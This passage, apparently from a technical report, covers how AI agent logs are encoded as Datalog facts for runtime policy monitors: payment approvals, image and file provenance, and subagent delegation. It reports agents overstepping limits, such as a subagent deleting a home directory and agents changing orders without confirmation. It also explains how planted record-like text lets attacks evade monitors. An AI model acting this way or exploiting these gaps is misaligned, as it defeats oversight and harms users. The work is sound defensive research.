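The worst-case method causes more false alarms as the run gets longer. Twenty messages that each have a 3% chance of mentioning the protected company give a worst-case risk of 60%, compared with 46% if the messages are independent. An engineer who knows how the errors are correlated can specify this to lower the bound. An exact calculation also becomes slow as the number of facts grows, because n facts have up to 2^n combinations of true and false. The paper instead uses a smaller calculation that tracks only pairs of facts and can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it.

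The starting numbers still have to be estimated. For a detector's failure rate, the paper suggests testing the detector on labelled examples and using the upper end of a confidence interval. A detector that made no mistakes on 100 examples could still have a failure rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. The method also assumes that attackers can't cause detector failures. This is reasonable for Harrow's own files, but not for emails from strangers, who can choose their wording to avoid detection.

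### What "yes, go ahead" approves

The employee's answer contains no payee and no amount. An encoder can record it as a bare fact, as an answer to a particular question, or together with the payment described in that question:

```
user_confirmed.
confirms(m5, m4).
proposes(m4, "Northwind Print", 1840, "EUR").
```

These rows support three different definitions of an approved payment:

```
% any yes
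ok(C) :- call(C, send_money), user_confirmed.

% a yes to the latest proposal
ok(C) :- call(C, send_money), latest_proposal(C, Q),
    confirms(M, Q), before(M, C).

% a yes to this payee and amount
ok(C) :- payee_name(C, P), amount(C, V, U),
    proposes(Q, P, V, U), confirms(M, Q), before(M, C).
```

Here `latest_proposal(C, Q)` means that Q is the last message before call C in which the agent asked for permission to do something. A payment with no `ok` row is a violation. Now suppose the agent pays Northwind 1,840 euros in each of these situations:

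| Before the payment | Any yes | Yes to the latest proposal | Yes to payee and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee never said yes | detected | detected | detected |
| She said yes to paying a courier, then the agent asked about Northwind and didn't wait for an answer | missed | detected | detected |
| She said yes to paying a courier, and the agent never asked about Northwind | missed | missed | detected |
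| She said yes to Northwind once, and the agent has already paid the invoice | missed | missed | missed |
| She said yes to Northwind, then the agent asked whether to archive the email and got no answer | correctly allowed | false alarm | correctly allowed |

Only the version with payee and amount detects the payment in both cases where the employee had approved a different one. It accepts the same approval twice, so Harrow still needs the separate rule against paying an invoice twice.

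FORGE's two customer-service policies differ in much the same way. The airline policy uses a bare `UserConfirmed()`, which any confirmation in the customer's earlier messages satisfies. The retail policy has a second condition:

```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a), IsWriteTool(a),
    not UserConfirmed(), not PreservedConfirmation(a).
```

According to Palumbo and colleagues, an earlier confirmation carries over in retail only if the agent's proposal matches the action's arguments and concerns the same order. The simplified listing doesn't define `UserConfirmed()`, but the second condition would be pointless if just any "yes" satisfied the first, so the retail version is presumably narrower. It also avoids the false alarm in the last row of the table, because a later question doesn't cancel a confirmation that matches the action.

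The retail policy denied 27 calls for lack of confirmation, while the published breakdown of airline denials lists none for this reason. The two domains have different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the airline policy allowed unconfirmed changes.

The benchmark's scores wouldn't reveal such changes either, because τ²-Bench doesn't check whether a confirmation was valid. Palumbo and colleagues found two retail runs without FORGE in which the agent changed an address without asking first and still received a full score.

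Other bare facts have the same weakness. The airline policy forbids checked bags unless `UserRequestedBags()` holds, and that rule denied 22 calls. But as printed, the rule doesn't compare numbers of bags, so a customer who asked for one could be charged for three.

To write the more detailed rows, an encoder has to interpret both the question and the answer. Simple patterns are unreliable because "yesterday" contains "yes" and "don't go ahead" contains "go ahead". Results also depend on how strict the pattern is. In the runtime-verification study, a loose pattern for approval language in users' messages in STAC matched nearly twice as many chains as a strict one. A language model can handle more phrasings, but it might still record "yes, if the scan matches" as an unconditional approval.

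For payments, it's better to avoid the interpretation. The program can show the employee the exact payee, account and amount of the candidate action, with a button to approve it. The encoder then copies the row from the button's data. This also closes a gap in the version with payee and amount, which compares only the payee's name, so the employee's "yes" would still match if the agent paid a different account under the name "Northwind Print". Without a button, Harrow also needs the `known_account` rule.

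### Text that looks like a record

One of the banking rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* flags a transfer unless the payee's account appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in a payment record. The rule depends on where the encoder gets these trusted accounts, and the encoder recognizes payment records by the layout of their text. A similar rule for office tasks flags emails to anyone who hasn't appeared in a directory-style field.

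The study then tested what happens if an attacker imitates the layout. It added one line containing the attacker's account or address to each successful attack that the rules had flagged. When the line looked like a record, the banking rule no longer flagged 379 of 403 runs (94%), and the office rule no longer flagged 201 of 203 (99%). When the line mentioned the account or address in ordinary prose, both rules still flagged every run. The test involved no agent, so the figures measure how easily the monitor can be misled, not how often an attack would succeed.

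Accepting only text from tools doesn't solve the problem, because planted text usually arrives through a tool. The office rule already had this restriction. The fix that worked was to accept a value only if it came from the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually made. In Harrow's schema, that looks like this:

```
known_account(V) :-
    call(C, list_contacts), output_of(O, C), entry(O, "account", V).
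```

With this kind of condition, the planted lines reversed no alarms, and the rules flagged as many successful attacks and harmless runs as before. The two versions of each rule therefore look equally good on runs without planted text, and telling them apart requires a test in which an attacker plants text.

The study tested only this family of attacks. Its fix doesn't cover an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or take control of the tool that answers it. The study also proposes requiring that trusted contacts predate the session, that approvals name the exact payee and amount, and that new payees be explicitly confirmed. It couldn't test these conditions because the recorded runs lack the necessary fields.

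A policy author also has to decide which lookups to trust. Reading the inbox is a lookup, but its output contains whatever strangers have written. Even a genuine payment history may include too many people, because it lists anyone who has ever sent Harrow money. The rule above accepts only the contact list, so it is safe as long as outsiders can't edit that list and `output_of` uses identifiers that the program assigned.

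## Images, files and other non-text outputs

In the invoice run, the customer number 7714 appears only on Northwind's scan. It is easy to search for the number in an outgoing email, but showing that the agent got it from the scan also requires facts that record what the scan contained and where it came from.

### Content parts in current formats

Northwind's email (o1) has a text part and an image part, the only two types of content part in Invariant Labs' format.

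OpenTelemetry, a project that defines common formats for software logs, has separate message parts for non-text content in its Python code. A `Blob` part holds the bytes themselves, a `File` part holds a file's identifier, and a `Uri` part holds an address. Each also has a media type, such as `image/png`, and a modality (image, video or audio). A tool's result, however, goes into a part whose `response` field can hold anything, so an image that `read_inbox` returns may be nested in tool-specific JSON rather than stored in one of these typed parts.

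The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, defines types for tool results. In the July version, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists text, images, audio, embedded files and links. Images and audio arrive as bytes encoded as text. A link contains only an address, so the log of the result doesn't include the linked file.

An MCP result can also contain a JSON value in a field called `structuredContent`, and the standard recommends repeating that JSON in a text part. If an encoder writes rows for both, it records every value twice. The two can also differ. In one of the standard's examples, the JSON lists two users with their identifiers, while the text part is a sentence that omits the identifiers. A policy that checked only the JSON would miss instructions that a malicious tool had put only in the text.

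Parts can also have an intended audience. The standard's example image is labeled for the user, and a program that follows this label may never send the image to the model. The `shown` relation therefore needs a column that identifies the part.

### What joining the parts loses

The simplest encoding runs text recognition on every image and joins all the text of an event into one string. Suppose the email's text ends with the line "Customer 7714" in run A, while in run B that line is at the top of the scan. The joined string is the same:

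```
Please pay 1,840 euros.
Customer 7714
Total: 1,840 euros
```

If the agent then writes "customer 7714" in an email, only run B breaks Harrow's rule against sending out text that the agent saw only in an image, even though both runs are encoded as the same facts.

Labels computed from the joined string have the same problem. If a detector finds planted instructions in o1, a reviewer can't tell whether they were in the email or on the scan. The label's start and end positions don't help, because they count characters in a string that isn't in the log. Joining can also create matches that neither part contains. For example, a search for 7714 will match if one part ends in 77 and the next begins with 14.

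Invariant Labs' *Images* describes `ocr`, a function that rules can call to extract text from images with the program Tesseract. One example checks a message's text and its images separately, which avoids the collision. But `ocr` returns a plain list of strings, with no column for the source image or the Tesseract version.

### A schema for parts

An encoder can give each part its own row and store any text computed from it separately:

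```
part(o1, 0, "text/plain", "inline").
part(o1, 1, "image/png", "file-881").
hash(o1, 1, "9f2c41").
extracted(o1, 1, ocr, "Customer 7714 ...", "scan-reader", 2).
extracted(o1, 1, caption, "a scanned invoice", "captioner", 5).
```

The columns of `part` are the event, the part's position, its media type and a reference to its content. A content hash is a short code computed from the bytes (shortened further here). With a good hash function, two different files practically never get the same code. Each `extracted` row records its source part, the kind of text, and the extractor and its version. The kind matters because a caption contains the captioner's words, which may not appear in the image. A voice message also gets a `transcript` row, ideally with start and end times.

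To check the rule about images, the encoder also picks out names, numbers and addresses from each part. `sent(C, V)` lists the same kinds of values in an outgoing email:

```
value(o1, 0, text, "1840").
value(o1, 1, ocr, "1840").
value(o1, 1, ocr, "7714").

in_text(C, V) :- value(E, _, text, V), source(E), before(E, C).
violation(C) :-
    call(C, send_email), sent(C, V),
    value(E, _, ocr, V), before(E, C), not in_text(C, V).
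```

The amount passes because the email's text also contains it, provided the encoder writes "1,840" and "1840" the same way. The customer number, 7714, doesn't pass. `source` holds for user messages and tool outputs, but not for the agent's own messages or the subagent's summary of the scan. Otherwise the agent could mention 7714 in its question to the employee, and that mention would count as a separate source for the number.

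| What the encoder keeps of the scan | Grade of the violation |
|---|---|
| a `part` row and the values found on it | direct |
| a `part` row and the image file | machinery: text recognition inside the rule |
| its text, joined with the email's text | lost |
| nothing | lost |

In the last case, the facts are the same whether the agent copied 7714 from the scan or made the number up.

The agent could also send the number out by attaching the scan itself, so `sent` has to include values from attachments.

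### How often extraction goes wrong

Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, tested eight models on extracting fields from invoices and receipts. They compared giving the model the image with converting the image to text first. A field counted as correct only if it matched exactly, apart from spacing and date format:

| Documents | Best model, from the image | Best model, after conversion to text |
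|---|---|---|
| clean invoices | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| scanned invoices | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| scanned receipts | 87.5% | 47.0% |

The gap is a problem for monitors because, if the agent's model reads the image directly and the encoder uses a weaker text converter, the agent can copy out text that the encoder never recorded. On the clean invoices, the models had the most trouble with international bank account numbers, often confusing zeros with the letters O or U. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. However, the test documents were public, so the models may have seen them in training.

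*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 750 synthetic bank checks with four fields each. The best of five commercial systems got all four fields right on only 45.4% of the checks. The systems read amounts fairly reliably but often returned extra dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst case, returned 686 wrong dates along with 304 correct ones. An extra value could wrongly satisfy a rule that grants permission when any extracted value matches.

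Small open models did much better after training on 2,998 similar checks, and the best got all four fields right on 88.9% of checks. But when Patel and colleagues gave one of the trained models 400 checks in a different style, it returned the date 06/05/2024 for every one. All of its training checks were from 2024. An `extracted` row can therefore contain text that isn't in the image.

Models that fill in unclear text from context are prone to inventing text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents, warns that relying on context can become a liability when a page is badly damaged. According to *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), current models often fail on words that look plausible but mean nothing. Account numbers are likely to be hard too, since context offers little help with a smudged digit. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces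 a benchmark of damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions that marks which text is still reliable. The paper's own model beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points at answering without invented text.

An extractor that can report a smudged digit as unreadable is safer than one that always returns a complete number. For international bank account numbers, an external function can test the check digits, which catch most misread characters. Harrow can also compare the account number in the scan with the one in the contact list and ask a person about any difference.

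### When two files are the same

To join one use of a file to another, a rule needs to know whether they are the same file. A reference is whatever name or address the log contains. A hash identifies exact bytes. An artifact identifier is a name that the program gives to a document and keeps through copies and new versions. They give different answers:

| Case | Reference | Hash | Artifact identifier |
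|---|---|---|---|
| the agent opens the same file twice | same | same | same |
| Northwind attaches the same scan to two emails | usually different | same | different, unless the program links them |
| a tool makes a smaller copy of an image | different | different | same, if the program records the copying |
| the content at a web address changes | same | different | same, with a new version |

References are enough for a rule about places, such as a ban on opening files from a certain website. They can't show that a file changed. Suppose the employee approves sending receipt.pdf, and another program overwrites it before the agent sends it. With references alone, the facts match those of a run in which nobody touched the file. Adding hashes makes the violation direct:

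```
violation(C) :-
    attached(C, R, H), approved_file(R, G), H != G.
```

Hashes also catch a confidential file that the agent sends under a new name, and a scanned invoice that Northwind sends twice. If Northwind rescans the paper before sending it again, the hash will be different and the second invoice will look new.

To keep every version of a confidential document inside the firm, a rule needs artifact identifiers or a record of copying:

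```
secret(A) :- confidential(A).
secret(A) :- copied_from(A, B), secret(B).
violation(C) :- some_external(C), attached_artifact(C, A), secret(A).
```

Tracing a copy back to its original requires recursion, and it works only if every tool that makes copies also writes a `copied_from` row. If the agent takes a screenshot of a document, that row may be missing. A program could instead compare images by appearance, but this produces a similarity score and requires a cutoff for what counts as a copy.

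An encoder usually has to compute hashes itself. Neither Invariant's classes nor OpenTelemetry's Python code has a field for them, and Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous version of the standard, lists no such field for images. The encoder also has to choose which bytes to hash, because a program may shrink an image before sending it to the model, which gives the file on disk and the image in the request different hashes.

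Wu and colleagues match an artifact by any of its identifiers, which links a call where the agent refers to a file by name with one where it refers to the same file by address. But two suppliers may both send a file called invoice.pdf, so matching by filename alone can link unrelated documents.

Some artifacts exist only on a tool's server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. In the standard's example, one call creates a shopping basket with the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, and a later call uses that handle to add an item. The encoder can connect the two calls by matching the handle, but the protocol doesn't mark handles as special, so the encoder needs to know which field of each tool contains one.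 Because the model copies the handle, it could use the wrong one. The standard therefore advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle.

### Content that the log doesn't contain

Logs often leave out the content that a policy needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against recording prompts and outputs by default, because they are large and often sensitive. For production systems with these concerns, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the log. It does not yet define a common format for those references, so an encoder may need different code for each program.

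Suppose Harrow's log contains only a reference to the scan, and the encoder can't open it. No `value` rows come from the scan, so under the closed world convention the image rule treats it as blank. Separate rows can distinguish the possible reasons, where `processed` means that an extractor finished:

| Situation | Rows |
|---|---|
| the email had no image | none |
| the extractor found no text on the image | `part`, `processed` |
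| the extractor never ran | `part` |
| the encoder couldn't get the image | `part`, `unavailable` |

A policy can then report a case as undecided:

```
undecided(C) :-
    call(C, send_email), sent(C, V), not in_text(C, V),
    before(E, C), unavailable(E, _, _).
```

This rule finds emails that contain a value not found in any known text when some earlier content is unavailable. A person could then open the stored scan and look for the value. OpenTelemetry also makes tool arguments optional, so the log may lack the email's body. In that case `sent` is empty and the rule can't fire. The policy needs another line for calls whose arguments are unavailable.

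Truncated text can be worse than missing text because the encoder may record a wrong value as fact. OpenTelemetry allows logging code to cut individual messages while keeping the JSON valid, so the cut causes no parsing error. If it falls inside "1,840", the log may contain "1,84", which looks like a real amount. The encoder should mark the part as truncated and discard the last value before the cut.

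Redaction can make different values equal. If the logging code replaces every account number with the same word, the payment and the contact list produce these rows:

```
payee_account(c4, "[REDACTED]").
known_account("[REDACTED]").
```

Any payment now passes the check for a known account, including a payment to a thief's account. Replacing each account with its own code preserves the comparison. A plain hash is a poor code for short values, because anyone can hash all 10,000 four-digit customer numbers and look for a match. A hash that uses a secret key avoids this.

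These problems mainly affect later audits. A monitor that runs inside the program can read the scan before the logging code removes it, so the same rule may block an email during the run but fail to flag it in an audit a week later.

### Clicks on a screen

Some agents operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. A click is a pair of coordinates whose meaning depends on the screenshot. If the facts contain only `click(c12, 640, 410)`, a run in which the agent clicks "Save draft" looks the same as one in which it clicks "Pay now" at the same position.

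The encoder therefore has to link each click to the screenshot that the model used, and list what was on it:

```
click(c12, 640, 410).
based_on(c12, o11).
element(o11, "Pay now", 600, 390, 700, 430).

clicked(C, L) :-
    click(C, X, Y), based_on(C, S),
    element(S, L, X1, Y1, X2, Y2),
    X1 <= X, X <= X2, Y1 <= Y, Y <= Y2.
```

The four numbers in `element` are the left, top, right and bottom edges of the button. Finding the clicked button takes only comparisons, but the result depends on the source of the `element` rows. Many programs provide a list of their buttons and fields for screen readers, which is usually more reliable than recognizing them in an image. If the list omits the "Pay now" button, `clicked` has no row for a click on it, and a rule against clicking it never fires. A cautious policy would also stop clicks with no known target, but this would cause some false alarms.

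Click coordinates may need converting. If the screen is 2,560 pixels wide and the program shrinks screenshots to 1,280, a click at horizontal position 640 in the image lands at 1,280 on the screen. An encoder that mixes the two scales will look up the wrong button. When a dialog covers part of a page, the same point can fall inside two elements, so the encoder has to record which is on top.

The screen can also change after the screenshot. If a dialog opens before the click arrives, the agent may press a button that wasn't there when the model chose the coordinates. The click would still be recorded as a press of the old button. Taking a second screenshot just before the click makes this error less likely, but the screen can still change between the two.

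The effect of keyboard input also depends on earlier actions. Typed text goes into whichever field is active, and pressing Enter may submit a payment without any click on "Pay now". If the monitor can intercept the request that the browser sends to the bank, it's safer to check that, because it contains the account and amount however the agent submitted the form.

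## Subagent runs and delegation

The check of Northwind's scan (c3) started a second agent, which read an instruction, made its own calls and wrote an answer. The main agent's log shows c3 as one call and one output, like any other tool call. An encoder has to choose how much of the second run to record and how to connect it to the first.

Two violations test this choice. In the first, the subagent does something the invoice agent may not do. Suppose the subagent adds an account to the contact list, which Harrow doesn't let the invoice agent edit because the list determines which accounts the agent may pay.

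In the second case, untrusted text reaches the email to finance through the subagent's summary. To isolate it, suppose the main agent never opens the inbox. It asks the subagent how much Harrow owes Northwind and emails the answer to finance. The subagent can look in Harrow's own order records or read Northwind's scanned invoice, and only the scan is untrusted.

### Three encodings of one subagent

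The simplest encoding treats the subagent as an opaque tool:

```
call(c3, run_subagent).
output_of(o3, c3).
```

The facts show neither violation because they are the same whether or not the subagent edited the contact list, and whether the amount came from the order records or the scan. Harrow could treat every subagent's output as untrusted, but that would also flag the run that used only its own records.

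A second encoding puts the subagent's events into the main sequence, between c3 and o3:

```
pos(c3, 8).
pos(s1, 9).     % the instruction
pos(s2, 10).    % the subagent's message
pos(s3, 11).    call(s3, edit_contacts).
pos(s4, 12).    % the tool's output
pos(s5, 13).    % the subagent's answer
pos(o3, 14).
```

A ban on `edit_contacts` now catches s3. But suppose a bookkeeping agent, which is allowed to edit the list, writes to the same log and starts its own subagent. These rows don't record which agent started which subagent, so no rule can distinguish a permitted edit from a forbidden one.

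Flattening can also break the approval rules. Programs often give a subagent its instruction in a message with the role "user". In a flat log, the main agent's "pay this if the scan matches" can look like consent from the employee.

The third encoding keeps the runs separate and joins them through the starting call:

```
run(main, invoice_agent, none).
run(check1, scan_checker, c3).
in_run(c3, main).
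in_run(s3, check1).
```

The columns of `run` are the run, the agent and the call that started it. If `role_may` lists the tools that each agent may use, one rule finds the forbidden edit:

```
violation(C) :-
    call(C, T), in_run(C, R), run(R, _, S),
    in_run(S, P), run(P, A, _), not role_may(A, T).
```

| Encoding | The subagent did what its delegator may not | Untrusted text reached the email through the summary |
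|---|---|---|
| opaque call | lost | lost |
| one flat sequence | direct with one delegating agent, lost if several share the log | machinery: comparisons, reliable only while one agent runs at a time |
| joined runs | direct for one level, recursion for more | machinery: recursion over links |

### Links across the boundary

The `run` rows show who started whom, but they don't connect the scan to the email. That takes two dependency links:

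```
link(s1, c3).    % the instruction comes from the call
link(o3, s5).    % the summary comes from the subagent's answer
```

Without the first link, the subagent's web search could send out a secret that the main agent put in the instruction, and no rule would connect the search to the instruction. Without the second, o3 depends only on c3, and the untrusted label from the scan stays in the subagent's run. When one agent sends a message to another, FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, links the outgoing message only to the incoming one.

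The label has to be passed along the link because summarizing can change the wording a detector would match. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), two rewrites turn "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" into "Improved login security".

Some subagent summaries can carry only a little influence from the text they summarize to the main agent. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime in which a subagent reads a public bug report without access to the project's files or the network. The program then reduces the subagent's reply to one of three words fixed in advance. Each call gives the report at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the main agent, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. This influence adds up over repeated calls, and nine calls allow 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of answers. An encoder could store the links from sources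 to these restricted replies in a separate relation, so that a policy can count them instead of treating each one like free text.

Information can also reach the main agent without going through the summary. Suppose the subagent adds the account 61-7740 to the contact list and returns a harmless-looking answer. If the main agent then lists the contacts again, the encoder writes `known_account("61-7740")`, and a payment to that account passes. The taint rules also miss the payment unless a link connects the new listing to the subagent's edit. The rule that matches reads and writes of the same file can supply this link, but only if the encoder records `edit_contacts` as a write to the list.

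*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a similar weakness in a memory system that trusts some sources more than others. An attack that sent false information through a trusted tool always succeeded when the information took on the tool's trust level, and never succeeded when it kept the low trust level of its original source. The paper leaves tracking sources through real tools to future work.

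Joining the runs can expose a leak that isn't visible in any single agent's log. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent reads a credential, another rewrites the text and a third emails it. The system keeps delegation, message and tool links separate, and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole graph. Across four benchmarks, it cut average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the best of three defenses that examine prompts or pending actions cut it to 27.5%. The improvement can't be attributed to the joined graph alone, because a language model also supplies many of SafeFlow's labels. The tested workflows were also small, with three to ten nodes each.

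None of these systems can follow a channel it doesn't record. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits its guarantee to settings where every tool call passes through the layer that keeps the labels.

### Finding the run behind an action

To assign an action to the right run, the monitor needs the identifier of the message that caused it at the point where the action happens. Palumbo and colleagues pass it there in two ways. Some agent frameworks, such as Langroid, build an object for each tool call. FORGE writes the identifier on this object when the framework creates it and reads it back when the call runs. For requests without such an object, FORGE stores the identifier in the variable described earlier, which belongs to the current execution context. If subagents running in parallel shared one global variable instead, a request from one could carry the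 identifier of a message from another, and a rule might accept an approval from the wrong run.

An action without an identifier has an ambiguous origin. In the drug-safety system that FORGE protects, the main program is allowed to look up candidate drugs when no agent message initiated the request. A subagent's request that had lost its identifier would look the same. If the program writes an explicit row such as `from_program(C)`, permission can depend on that row instead of on a missing fact.

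### Approvals that end with a session

The drug-safety system MALADE shows why a schema needs to distinguish runs of the same agent. It answers questions such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. DrugFinder chooses representative drugs, and Critic checks the choice. For each drug, DrugAgent queries FDAHandler for information from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database, and CategoryAgent combines the answers.

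Only FDAHandler may query the drug labels in that database, and only on behalf of a user with the `fda-access` role. Every delegation from DrugAgent starts a new session, which needs its own approval from the registration tool. FORGE enforces this limit with a relation called `DependsSameAgent`. In this section's schema, the policy could look like this:

```
same_run(A, B) :- depends(A, B), in_run(A, R), in_run(B, R).

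allowed(C) :-
    label_query(C), approval(O), same_run(C, O),
    in_run(C, R), run(R, "FDAHandler", _),
    acts_for(R, U), has_role(U, "fda-access").
```

The rule has to compare runs because the agent's name is the same in every session. The `depends` condition also rules out an approval that the agent requested in the same turn as the query, as it does with an edit and a scan in one turn.

Palumbo and colleagues ran three questions five times each, with and without enforcement, using GPT-4.1:

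| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized queries executed | 40 | 0 |
| Queries blocked | 0 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Mean time | 59.4 seconds | 67.3 seconds |
| Mean cost | $0.059 | $0.071 |

The two figures of 40 come from separate sets of runs. All 15 runs without enforcement broke the rule. Retries after refusals account for most of the extra time and cost.

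The experiment shows that agents can recover from a session limit, but provides little evidence on whether the approvals were worth having. FORGE's refusal message included an instruction to repeat the registration call until it succeeded, so approval mostly depended on the agent's persistence. The experiment also used only three questions, so a small loss of accuracy would be hard to notice.

### Approvals that should carry over

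A session limit would be wrong for some approvals. Suppose the employee approves 1,840 euros to Northwind, and the main agent then starts a subagent to make the payment. If the approval couldn't leave the main run, the subagent would have to ask her again about a payment she had just approved. Two rules express the difference:

```
% the approval stays in the run that received it
ok(C) :- approves(M, C), same_run(C, M).

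% the approval follows the payment into subagents
ok(C) :- approves(M, C), depends(C, M).
```

The second rule is better for this payment because the employee agreed to a payee and an amount, and it makes no difference to her which agent makes the payment. In MALADE, the approval covers a session's use of the database and names no particular query, so if it carried over, it would cover queries that nobody had considered. An approval that names an action can therefore still apply when a different agent performs that action, but an approval of an agent should usually end with the run.

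The limits on an approval must also carry over to the subagent. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. A row that only recorded permission to delete files would have allowed this, so the row must also specify the folder.

Xu and colleagues built 600 harmless office tasks to measure how often such limits get lost. In one, the agents check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but must not pay anything until the user approves. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a forbidden action in 0.4% of tasks. Where supervisor agents delegated to workers, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Most of the lost limits were dropped at the first handoff, even in the deepest hierarchies. Extra levels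 mainly gave the agents more chances to take a forbidden action after the limit had been lost.

The study compared two remedies. One checks every call against a policy derived from the user's original request. The other passes a policy down the chain, and each delegating agent may narrow it but not widen it:

| | Check against the original request | Pass down a narrowed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | reduced | none executed |
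| Necessary calls blocked | up to 3.5% | up to 54.5% |
| Change in tasks completed | at most 4.5 points | a loss of up to 36.3 points |

Passing the policy down failed because the delegating agents couldn't foresee what their workers would need and made the policy too narrow. The tasks were synthetic, and the program automatically approved every confirmation request, so the results don't show how either remedy would work with a real user.

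Code can do the narrowing instead. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a subagent's permissions are those that both its delegator and its own role have, and the surrounding program computes them. Datalog can do this for a chain of any length:

```
may(R, T) :- run(R, A, none), role_may(A, T).
may(R, T) :-
    run(R, A, C), in_run(C, P), may(P, T), role_may(A, T).
violation(C) :- call(C, T), in_run(C, R), not may(R, T).
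```

The encoder must write `none` only when a run had no delegator. If it also writes `none` when it can't find the call that started a run, a subagent gets all the permissions of its role.

This rule would also stop MALADE from working. DrugAgent isn't allowed to query the labels itself, so FDAHandler couldn't either, even though the system exists to let DrugAgent ask a specialist. A policy can handle both cases with two relations, one for the tools an agent may use and one for the permissions it may delegate.

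Designs for delegation are still new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds broad agreement that each step should preserve the delegation chain and narrow the permissions, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

### Who is asking

An "agent" column can mean four different things:

| Identity | Example | A rule that needs it |
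|---|---|---|
| agent name | scan_checker | only the scan checker may open attachments |
| agent instance | check1 | an approval counts only in the run that received it |
| authenticated identity | the certificate of Harrow's invoice program | only that program may use the payment service |
| person acted for | the employee | she may approve payments up to her own limit |

Logs may supply only some of these. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for an agent's name, identifier, version and conversation, but the encoder still has to decide which of them identifies a run. FORGE accepts a certificate, an identity token or an API key, and its own policy engine checks the credential so the agents' program can't supply a false identity. But if several subagents use the same certificate, the check confirms only which program they belong to.

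Subagent runs can inherit the person they act for from the first run in the chain. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that every agent's authority trace back to a permission from a human. That permission shouldn't be enough by itself, because giving each agent everything its user may do violates the principle of least privilege, according to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026). Under that principle, a program gets only the access its task needs.

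The personal assistant from FORGE's privacy case study needs a further distinction. In OpenClaw, the framework it runs on, one agent serves people on several messaging channels. Their conversations are separate, but the agent's memory is shared, so a medical detail from a private chat can turn up in an answer to a manager. Palumbo and colleagues replaced this agent with four, called personal, manager, projects and client, each with its own memory. All four work for the same person, Alex, so the person acted for can't tell them apart. The rules instead use the agent that asks and the agent that answers:

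```
can_query(personal, projects).
can_query(manager, personal).
can_query(projects, personal).
can_query(client, projects).

violation(Q) :- query(Q, A, B), not can_query(A, B).
```

FORGE checks each question before it reaches the other agent, and each answer before it goes back. The answering agent isn't told who asked, which makes it harder for a compromised agent to exploit the other's trust. The asker's name therefore doesn't appear in the answering agent's messages, and an encoder has to get it from the program. The asking model shouldn't supply the name either, because it could claim to be the personal agent, whose requests are exempt from the privacy rule. In the published example, the manager's agent states only what information it needs.

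The agents' memories don't store these exchanges, so an answer can't reappear later in an unrelated conversation. Only FORGE's event graph stores them, and the agents can't read it.

Checking pairs leaves a gap in the list above. The client agent may ask projects, and projects may ask personal. A client's question could therefore reach the personal agent in two permitted steps, and the second would name only projects as the asker. If each question starts a run of the answering agent, the `run` relation can recover everyone behind it:

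```
behind(Q, A) :- query(Q, A, _).
behind(Q, A) :- in_run(Q, R), run(R, _, P), behind(P, A).

violation(Q) :- query(Q, _, personal), behind(Q, client).
```

FORGE's other rules limit the damage by removing private reasons from the personal agent's answers and requiring a vice-president's approval before the projects agent replies to a client. However, an approved reply could still tell the client when Alex is free.

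### Depth, parallel runs and missing traces

Subagents that start further subagents can waste money or lose the user's limits, so some designs set a maximum depth. *AgentCap* (2026) also lists which types of agent may delegate to which, and checks every step back to the original permission before an action. Counting the depth takes recursion and addition:

```
depth(R, 0) :- run(R, _, none).
depth(R, N+1) :- run(R, _, C), in_run(C, P), depth(P, N).
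```

Reused call identifiers can make the engine run forever. If the subagent also numbers one of its calls c3, the facts include `in_run(c3, check1)`. The run check1 then appears to have started itself, and the engine keeps deriving greater depths. Including the run in the key, as suggested earlier, prevents this.

When subagents run in parallel, the encoder should number events only within each run, because a combined numbering would imply an order between runs that doesn't exist. Rules about totals or duplicates must still cover all the runs. If two subagents propose to pay the same invoice at once, there may be no earlier payment in either one's history. The rule for duplicate payments within a turn doesn't catch this, because the payments belong to different runs. The rule can instead compare the calls that started the two subagents, and block the payment from the subagent whose call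 comes later in the main agent's list.

A subagent on another company's server may return an answer and no trace. As with any gap in the log, its run then passes every rule against forbidden calls unless the encoder marks it:

```
run(ext1, carrier_agent, c8).
no_trace(ext1).

undecided(C) :- run(R, _, C), no_trace(R).
untrusted(O) :- output_of(O, C), undecided(C).
```

Harrow can still check what it sends to the other company and treat the answer as untrusted, but it can't check whether the remote agent passed the data on or started its own subagents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the companies test the combined system together, since no participant can evaluate it alone.

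If the other company does send its log, Harrow has to decide how far to trust it. A digital signature can show that nobody changed the log after the company signed it, but not that the company recorded every call. Even signed logs seem rare, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* found little reporting of traces protected against tampering.

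## What recorded runs and logging standards contain

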